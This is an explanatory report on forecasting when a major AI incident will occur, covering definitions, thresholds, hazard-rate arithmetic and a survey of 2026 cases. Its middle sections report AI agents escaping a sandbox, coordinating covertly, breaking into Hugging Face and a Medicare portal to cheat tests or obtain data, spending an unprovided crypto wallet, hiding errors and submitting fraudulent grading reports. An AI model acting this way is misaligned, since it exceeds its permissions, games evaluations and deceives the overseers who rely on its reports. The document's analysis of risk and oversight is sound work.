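# Forecasting when a major AI incident will happen

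## What counts as a major AI incident, and what it means to forecast its timing

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, a chatbot encouraging a suicide, and a software agent breaking into a network. Public databases list thousands of these incidents, most of them small. A major incident is one on the scale of a big industrial accident or worse, and forecasting its timing means estimating how likely one is to happen by a given date.

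Public discussion of a major AI incident usually compares it to an older disaster. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, told The Guardian in February 2026 that the Hindenburg fire had destroyed the world's interest in airships and that "a similar moment is a real risk for AI". The technology news site Futurism mentioned his remark alongside reports that AI executives fear a Chernobyl of their own. Mediafax's *Cercetătorii se tem că ar putea urma o catastrofă globală* reports that Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, told a conference in Beijing that almost everyone in the field could agree AI does not need a Chernobyl moment. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, as saying in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll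 see Chernobyl".

These people have different events in mind. Hinton described AI agents, acting alone or directed by people, attacking power generation and taking down power grids or the financial system for an extended period. In his scenario, the world could recover. Mario Herger, a technology trend researcher, prefers the phrase "AI Pearl Harbor". In a 2021 blog post quoted by The Independent, he set the threshold at thousands of deaths or the theft of hundreds of billions of euros from a government. Casper gave a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), an interview about a paper on AI-enabled terrorism.

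Historical disasters also don't settle how large an AI incident must be to count as major. The Hindenburg fire killed 36 people in 1937. The Chernobyl explosion and the acute radiation sickness that followed killed about 30 in 1986. The number of later cancer deaths is still disputed, and the economic losses were far larger than the Hindenburg's. Both became bywords for disaster largely because of how governments and the public reacted. An AI failure could kill 36 people on camera and wreck an industry, or kill several hundred over a year and attract little notice. The word "Chernobyl" could refer to either event, though their probabilities differ.

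### What databases and laws count

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, defines incidents broadly. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a meaningful causal role. In practice, the role is meaningful if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the only or main cause, and the editors record allegations without ruling on them. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the event usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked. The editors classify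 dangers that have not yet produced any event separately, as "issues".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses a different definition. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to one of those harms is an AI hazard. The worker who cuts the robot's power has therefore prevented an incident under the OECD's definition, although the database would count the event as one. Neither definition sets a minimum size, so a single injured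 person is enough for both. The OECD has also proposed terms for more severe events, including "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster". Its *Name it to tame it* presents these terms as clarifications that avoid being too prescriptive.

Legislators have written narrower definitions, because theirs trigger duties. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the main texts. Under the European Union's AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

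- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death suffices. A near miss does not count.

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, uses two terms that are easy to confuse, "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk". A critical safety incident is any of four things. The first two, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third is harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed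 to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's law defines "catastrophic risk" by more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". A "critical safety incident" need not meet those thresholds, so a news report that California has received its first one could refer to a mass-casualty attack or to a model that misled its developer and hurt nobody. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set its own threshold at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's wording.

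These laws will be of limited help to forecasters. The EU sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the EU authorities have no mandate to publish the reports they receive, and that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure. An event could meet a legal threshold without anyone outside the company and the regulator knowing.

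### Fixing the event

Three thresholds separate the sizes of event that public debate tends to mix:

- A **salient incident** is an AI failure that a government or the company responsible has officially acknowledged and that large international news organisations report widely, whatever the size of the harm.
- A **major incident** is a single event that kills at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of direct damage, with an AI system as a main cause.
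- A **catastrophe** is a single event that kills at least a million people or does at least $100 billion of damage, again with an AI system as a main cause.

Salient incidents, the kind that shock the public, have already happened. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette, and in July OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forecasting a first event therefore still makes sense only for the two larger thresholds.

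John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, did $10 billion of damage, and that very large attacks more often cost hundreds of millions. NotPetya's damage was ten times the money threshold for a major incident and a tenth of the threshold for a catastrophe. At $10 million per life, roughly the order of magnitude that US regulators use, the money and death thresholds for a major incident are equivalent, since $1 billion corresponds to 100 deaths. But the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe corresponds to only 10,000 deaths, far below the death threshold of a million. A forecaster's probability of a catastrophe in the next few years will therefore probably depend mostly on the money threshold.

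Defining a major AI incident means choosing which kinds of cause count, as well as how large the incident must be. In a malfunction, an AI system does harm that neither its operator nor its user asked for. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Casper's threshold covers terrorism and therefore only misuse, while Hinton's warning covers both. Real cases can be hard to classify. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* describes a campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which "rogue AI agents" reportedly hit two banks, which suggests malfunction. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* describes a hacker who used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, an account that suggests plain misuse.

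A looser test would count any incident involving AI, which would make the forecast easier but less useful. As more programmers, hackers and hospital staff use AI every day, almost every large accident or attack will involve some AI system, so the probability would approach certainty even if AI became no more dangerous. Requiring AI to be "a main cause" avoids this problem, but people can still disagree about which incidents qualify.

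Some harm builds up across many small events. Gomez and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 people a week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Each image or conversation falls far below any threshold, and SB 53 has no provision for adding them up, whereas European rules on digital failures in finance require firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. This gap also matters for loss of control. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili, co-author of a report on that risk, argues that it happens incrementally and that the most dangerous version is too gradual for anyone to notice in time. A forecast of single events leaves such harm out, so it can be low even when the total damage from AI is high.

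Forecasters also need a rule for what counts as a single event. If one faulty model update kills two patients in each of 80 hospitals during the same week, a forecaster has to decide whether that is one event or 80. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. The most workable convention is to treat one fault in one continuous episode as one event. Atherton and McGregor similarly allow a coordinated campaign with the same actors, tools and objective to form one incident.

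Somebody must also attribute the harm to AI. This could be the company, a government inquiry, a court or most of the press, and they may disagree for years or stay silent. After a US strike killed more than 160 people at an Iranian school in 2026, Futurism noted that the military refused to say whether AI had helped to plan it. The death toll is above the threshold for a major incident, so the only dispute is over the role of AI.

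An invented case shows how these choices can determine whether a major incident counts as having happened before the end of 2027. An AI agent manages the power grids of six neighbouring utilities. On 30 December 2027 an extortion gang sends it a forged maintenance order, hoping to cause a one-hour outage as a demonstration. The agent obeys, then spends four days reversing every attempt by human operators to restore the supply, which neither the gang nor the utilities wanted. Sixty people die during the blackout, and another 70 die in January from cold and interrupted medical treatment. No single utility's area has more than 40 deaths. Burnt-out equipment and spoiled goods cost $600 million, and lost business costs $4 billion. In March 2029 a government inquiry names the agent as a main cause.

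| Choice | "Yes" if the question counts | "No" if the question counts |
|---|---|---|
| Size | all 130 deaths, or lost business as well as direct damage | only deaths during the blackout, and only direct damage |
| Cause | any event with AI as a main cause | only malfunctions that no attacker set off |
| Single event | one fault and its consequences as one event | each utility's blackout separately |
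| Attribution | an official finding, whenever it comes | only findings published by the end of 2027 |
| Date | the day the blackout began | the day the hundredth person died |

Any one entry in the right-hand column makes the answer "no". Two forecasters with the same beliefs about AI could give very different probabilities if only one of them reads "by the end of 2027" as a deadline for the inquiry. For estimating risk, the left-hand column is better on most rows. Under it, deaths that investigators trace to the event count even if they come later, the date is the day the event began, and the finding may come afterwards. Lost business is the exception, because the threshold refers to direct damage. Malfunction and misuse both count, but it is better to estimate them separately because they have different causes.

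### From a rate to a probability

Once the event is defined, the forecaster needs a starting estimate, such as a base rate. A base rate is how often this kind of event has happened in comparable past cases, and the set of cases chosen as comparable is the reference class. Suppose, with invented figures, that five technologies had a total of ten major accidents over their first ten years of wide use. The base rate is ten accidents in 50 technology-years, or 0.2 per technology per year. Adding five more technologies that had no major accident in their first ten years halves the rate to 0.1, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Much disagreement between forecasters comes from choosing different reference classes, even though they accept the same history.

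Calendar years are also a crude measure of how often something could have gone wrong. Exposure is the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, such as miles driven, tasks run or years of use. Mengesha and colleagues define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". If an AI agent fails badly once in every ten million tasks, it will average one bad failure a year when it runs ten million tasks a year and five when it runs 50 million, with no change in the agent. To separate exposure from danger, Mengesha and colleagues propose a question with four blanks: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which countable event is the harm, and over what period. Wording a question this way shows which figures are missing. For instance, one might ask how many blackouts killing at least 100 people occur per year among power grids that let AI agents operate switches.

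The last of the basic terms is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays constant, the probability of at least one event within a period is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The formula follows from chopping time into small steps. At a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance in any one month is about 0.2/12, or 1.7%, so the chance of getting through that month without the event is 98.3%. Getting through a whole year means getting through twelve such months in a row, and 0.983 multiplied by itself twelve times is about 0.82. With ever smaller steps the product settles at exp(−0.2), also about 0.82. That leaves an 18% chance that the event happens within the year. Over three years the chance is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%.

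At a rate of 0.2 events a year, the chance of at least one event in three years is less than 60%. Multiplying 0.2 by three gives the average number of events, 0.6, which includes the extra events in periods that have two or three. The formula also assumes a constant rate, so a quiet year leaves the chance for the next year unchanged. That is hard to believe of a technology whose abilities and use are growing quickly, but the formula is still the simplest way to translate between rates, dates and probabilities.

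Some common warnings give little information about when an incident will happen. "Something's eventually going to happen," Casper told the Harvard Gazette. That is true at any constant rate above zero. An event with a rate of 0.01 a year has a 1% chance of happening within a year and a 63% chance within a century, while an event with a rate of 1 a year has a 63% chance within a year. Both will eventually happen, but they call for very different preparations. Casper added that the trends suggest credible risks within months or a year or two, but he gave no probability. He also describes safety work as lowering the rate at which very bad incidents happen, which is easier to quantify. For example, halving a rate of 0.2 a year would cut the three-year chance from 45% to 26%.

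A forecast that gives a date but no probability is hard to evaluate. According to Digital Trends, several AI industry insiders told Axios in the autumn of 2026 that they expected a major incident within six to 12 months, most likely a large cyberattack. "Expected" could mean a wide range of probabilities. If it means 60% within a year, the implied hazard rate is about 0.9 a year and the chance within the first six months is 37%. If it means 95%, the rate is about 3 a year and the six-month chance is 78%. A year without such an event would be unremarkable if the insiders meant 60%, since it would have a 40% chance of happening, but strong evidence that they were wrong if they meant 95%.

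Forecasters can seem to agree or disagree only because they have different sizes of event in mind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur. Notch could still agree with the insiders, since Amodei's scenario is a catastrophe and theirs might cost a hundredth as much. If a cyberattack blacks out one large city for two days before Hinton's forecast period ends on 31 December 2027, there will be no agreed way to decide whether he was right.

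## The serious incidents up to December 2026, and which thresholds they meet

Whether the worst cases count depends on how large a role AI must have played in causing the harm. On a strict reading, a case counts only if an AI malfunction was a main cause. On a loose reading, any involvement of an AI system is enough, even if criminals were using it or people made the decisive mistake. The definition of a major incident falls between the two, because it includes misuse but requires AI to be a main cause. The choice matters little for the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in 2026, because the companies agree that their models carried them out and the harm was small. It matters much more for the cases that killed the most people or cost the most money.

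### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live servers behind Hugging Face's website for sharing AI models and data. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see the most they could do, and ran them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and an unreleased research model that did most of the hacking.

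OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains the attack as an attempt to cheat. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might hold them. Most already had the answer that the test required, but many carried on because they believed the grader would also check how they had reached it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

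That post and OpenAI's longer technical report give the following dates:

- 12 May: An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. A message board grows out of such notes.
- 26 May: Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team notices both the message board and the internet access.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
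- 4–5 July: Agents overload an internal service and knock it out. OpenAI discovers that someone has gained administrator access to the service, takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials.
- 7–8 July: Cybersecurity evaluations resume. Within a day, agents are back on the internet and have a new message board.
- 10–13 July: Agents find login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and use them to break in.
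- 16 July: Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent of unknown origin.
- 19–21 July: An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' activity. The next day it connects them to the Hugging Face attack, and the day after that it admits its involvement publicly.

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but stopping that one run might not have prevented the attack. The evaluations did stop in early July, and OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents got out again within a day of the restart. Poor communication inside the company was probably the more damaging failure. One team had seen the message board in May and the on-call responders had identified it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents were pooling their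 work.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they altered a private repository, but the change never reached released software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

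These breaches were serious but fell far short of a major incident. Nobody died, and Hugging Face's disclosure lists no financial loss. Even if the clean-up had cost the two companies a combined $50 million, an illustrative figure, that would be a twentieth of the money threshold.

Accounts differ on who noticed the attack, and when. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, wrote that OpenAI did not know about it until Hugging Face told the company weeks later. OpenAI's report describes an internal alert on 19 July, after which the company found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. "Weeks" does not fit the published dates, since OpenAI made the connection nine days after the agents first got into the servers. But even by OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had contained and announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own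 models were responsible. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who agree on that order of events.

On the day OpenAI released its report, two outside AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis checking its account. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the decision of 27 June.

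Neither OpenAI nor anyone else had asked for the harm, so the strict reading applies. One could object that this was no malfunction, because OpenAI had told its models to hack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, described the event as testing that "demonstrated advanced AI-enabled cyber exploitation techniques". But the models' task was to attack software inside the test, and one agent's written reasoning called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" before the agents went ahead.

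The reaction was much larger than the damage. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", and by late August the company was calling it a "warning shot" for the world. On 23 July two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, citing the intrusion as an example. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to throttle or shut down their most powerful models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's duty to report incidents applies only outside structured testing, so it would not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raised a similar doubt about European reporting rules, which may not cover models that a company uses only internally.

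Few events have met the test for a salient incident as clearly as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, and in August Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft backed him. Martin attributes the debate over a slowdown partly to the attack. Inc. Russia reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over unsafe testing, and that the complaint mentions at least 80 cyber incidents. OpenAI replied that every large developer faces such risks and that the suit singles out one company.

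### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's other published cases

About three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal model without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, where it got past the restrictions, read parts of internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server.

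OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told the government on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion.

The portal held only aggregate figures on healthcare use, and OpenAI found no evidence that its model had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Human hackers have done far more harm in Australia, as in the 2022 attack on the insurer Medibank, which compromised the data of about 9.7 million people (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Yet Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised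 the portal breach with OpenAI's chief executive and announced it while attending the UN General Assembly. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, called it "a significant escalation in seriousness". The breach is a salient incident on either description, and both can be right, because Marles was describing the harm while Chiodo was comparing the breach with earlier agent incidents.

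It came to light through a review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. The cases date from January to 6 October, with most in May or June, and OpenAI often took months to discover or disclose them. In one case that OpenAI marked "critical", a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then described the funds as "effectively abandoned". In the October case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

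The total of 19 is a poor measure of harm, because the reporting rules OpenAI adopted in September can include cases that hurt no one. AFP's report in Khaleej Times described the first six cases published under those rules as having no significant consequences. They included cases of models hiding errors and inventing data. As a group, the 19 cases count as salient, because OpenAI has acknowledged them and international news organisations have covered them. Most would probably not count as salient on their own, and none comes close to a major incident.

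The list is also unlikely to be complete. Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. This is a good reason to distrust any count of small break-ins, but a weaker reason to suspect a hidden major incident. A hundred deaths or a billion-dollar loss is hard to conceal, although AI's role in it would be easier to hide.

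### Minab, Binance and the South Korean banks

The deadliest case of 2026, and the least settled, is the US strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February, the day the US-Israeli war on Iran began. It killed more than 160 people, about 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes the campaign's use of Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir. Maven uses AI to help analysts find and select targets, and it helped the military strike more than 1,000 in 24 hours.

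According to press reports citing US officials, the school strike resulted from outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November.

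Whether the strike was a major incident depends on what caused it. If Maven picked out the school as a military site and officers trusted it, the strike was a malfunction and a major incident even on the strict reading. If officers took the target from an old list and the software only processed it, AI was involved but was hardly a main cause. The strike is harder to classify if officers relied too much on the software. With a thousand targets in 24 hours, people may well have checked less than they would have at a slower pace, though that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. An inquiry could reasonably call such over-reliance a failure of the officers, the system or both.

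The AI Incident Database records only allegations, so it cannot resolve the question. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the strike as Incident 1492, under a title that describes the targeting system as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated.

Minab does not yet qualify even as a salient incident, because no government or company has acknowledged an AI failure there. The Medicare portal breach qualifies, although it hurt nobody. A later finding could change the record. If an inquiry in 2028 finds that the targeting system was at fault in Minab, the first major AI incident will have happened in February 2026, and forecasts made since then of when the first one would occur will have been about a past event.

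The most expensive case is a theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Hackers took about $6.3 billion in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (The Record, 2026). Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps had needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools*, 2026).

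The sum is more than six times the money threshold. An economist might call the theft a transfer, but Binance lost the money directly, so it is reasonable to count it as direct damage. The strict reading excludes the case anyway, because the thieves were deliberately using the tool to do harm. Whether AI was a main cause depends on what they would have done without the tool. The FBI blamed the same group for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, and the accounts of that theft do not involve a hijacked AI tool. With that record and months to prepare, the group might well have found another way into Binance. On present evidence, the Binance case looks more like a very large conventional theft with an AI component than a major AI incident, though a detailed technical account could change that.

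The breaches at South Korean banks, which some reports blame on "rogue AI agents" and others on a hacker using AI models, are much smaller. If a hacker directed the agents, they did what their user wanted and were not rogue. Either way, the breaches meet the salient threshold at most. If 50,000 customers had data stolen (an assumed figure within the reported tens of thousands), the damage would have to average $20,000 per customer to reach $1 billion, which is implausible for stolen data.

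### Older automation disasters

The AI Incident Database also lists disasters that happened before the current generation of AI. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 189 people off Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which automatically lowered the nose when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

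Each crash killed more than 100 people, and investigators identified MCAS as central to both. Neither Boeing nor the pilots wanted what it did, so if MCAS was an AI system, the world has already had two major incidents on the strict reading. But MCAS followed a fixed rule written by engineers and learned nothing from data. According to the recitals of the EU's AI Act, its definition of AI should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". That would exclude MCAS. It is also the better choice for forecasting, because a definition that includes fixed rules would take in autopilots, lifts and railway signals, whose accident record is a poor guide to systems that learn their behaviour and can surprise their makers. The crashes are still a useful precedent for how people come to trust automation that depends on one faulty input.

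In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, nearly $1 trillion of market value had disappeared. In a joint report later that year, the two US market regulators traced the start of the crash to one large investor. Its automated program sold futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion at a pace tied to trading volume, without regard to price. Other firms' trading programs then bought and resold the contracts among themselves, and many withdrew from the market.

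The $1 trillion drop in the Flash Crash would be ten times the money threshold for a catastrophe, but most of that value returned the same afternoon, and exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. The remaining losses fell on people who had sold near the bottom and whose trades stood. Each of those trades also had a buyer who gained, so the losses fit poorly as direct damage. Most of the programs also appear to have followed fixed trading rules, so the case has the same weakness as MCAS. Counting it as an AI catastrophe would require both a very broad definition of AI and a measure of damage that ignores the recovery.

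Atherton's roundup contains another old case that is an even stronger challenge to the loose reading. In February 2023, Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones reportedly underestimated the earthquake near Kahramanmaraş, Turkey, and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000. Some of them might have reached safety with a few seconds' notice, but nobody knows whether that number is nearer ten or a thousand. The earthquake would have destroyed the same buildings with or without a warning. If involvement alone were enough, the whole death toll would count as an AI incident, which is a good reason to use the loose reading only as an upper limit.

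### Which thresholds AI has crossed

Several AI incidents have met the threshold for a salient incident, even on the strict reading, most clearly the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. Official acknowledgement alone is a weak test, because minor incidents can receive it too. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate issued a notice about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. Wide international coverage distinguishes the larger break-ins from cases like that.

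Whether a major incident has happened is contested. Excluding programs that follow fixed rules, the strict count up to 5 December 2026 is zero or one, depending on whether Minab counts. The definition also allows misuse, which could add Binance and bring the count to two. The loose reading gives at least two in 2026 alone. A forecaster who starts from "it has never happened" is therefore judging that neither Minab nor Binance counts, and should say so.

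No catastrophe has happened on any reasonable reading. The Binance theft was about a sixteenth of the money threshold, and the deaths plausibly attributable to an AI system are far below a million. Nothing larger had appeared in the news by 5 December. Researchers reported critical flaws in the web language PHP in October, but these had led to no known mass attack by late that month, according to SC Media UK.

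| Case | Harm | Strict reading (malfunction) | Loose reading (involvement) | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Code run on 41 servers; credentials and private code taken | Salient | Salient | Who noticed, and when |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Internal files read; no patient records found to be affected | Salient | Salient | How serious a precedent it is |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases, 2026 | Unauthorised downloads, a payment and other misbehaviour | Salient as a group | Salient as a group | How many cases remain unpublished |
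| Minab school strike, February 2026 | More than 160 deaths | None yet; major if an inquiry blames the AI system | Major | What AI contributed |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | About $6.3 billion stolen | None, because it was misuse | Major | Whether the hijacked tool was a main cause |
| South Korean banks, 2026 | Data of tens of thousands of customers stolen | Salient at most | Salient at most | Rogue agents or a hacker's tools |
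| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 189 and 157 deaths | Two major incidents if fixed rules count as AI | Same | Whether MCAS was AI |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Nearly $1 trillion of market value lost, most of it briefly | None | Catastrophe only if temporary losses count | What counts as damage, and as AI |
| Android earthquake alerts, 2023 | Unknown share of more than 50,000 deaths | None that anyone can establish | Major if the earthquake's whole toll counts | How many people a warning would have saved |

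## What the rising counts of AI incidents do and do not show

Too few incidents might count as major to show a trend. Small incidents are much more common, and people who expect a major one soon often cite their rising number. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, also gives figures from the OECD's monitor, which recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and an average of 326 a month over six months.

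Both databases have kept growing since. The AI Incident Database added 466 entries in a year, judging by the entry numbers in Atherton's roundups: 101 between August and October 2025, 108 in the next three months, 109 in the three after that, and 148 between May and July 2026. The OECD's monitor held 14,530 incidents and hazards in spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and about 19,273 by late November.

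Simple arithmetic can turn these counts into a forecast. Suppose that one recorded incident in 2,000 is major, a share assumed purely for illustration. If the AI Incident Database's yearly total keeps growing by 55%, it will record about 1,440 incidents in 2026 and 2027 together, and the expected number of major ones is 0.72. The chance of at least one is then 1 − exp(−0.72), or 51%. If the yearly total stays at its 2025 level instead, the chance is 30%. This method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing which system will fail, or how.

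*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI, treats the same yearly totals as evidence of accelerating harm. It also calls them severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of very serious cases. The percentage growth was steady, at 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Underreporting is plausible, and it would lower the totals, but it would distort their growth rate only if the share of incidents that the database catches changed. If the database catches 5% of incidents every year, its total will grow as fast as the true one.

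So the arithmetic depends on the counts rising at the same rate as the real number of harmful events, and on a constant share of those events being severe.

### How an incident gets into a database

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles, and on editors, who decide which events qualify. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit what they happen to come across in their reading. Because so few people send most of the submissions, a change in one person's habits can change the total.

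Atherton, who edits the database, gives the example of Kosovo, where reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around the election prompted a closer look at the local press and then a search for earlier incidents that foreign media had missed. At least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Kosovo is very unlikely to have had a tenth of the world's AI incidents, and Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. But this search explains only part of the increase. Without those 15 entries, there would still have been 133 new ones, 22% more than in the previous three months.

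Many of the new entries also describe old events. Of the first 122 in the same batch, only about a third have a date between May and July 2026, and one goes back to 2020. The 466 entries added in a year therefore include incidents from earlier years. Late additions can also make recent growth look slower than it was, since the total for 2025 will probably rise as editors find cases they missed.

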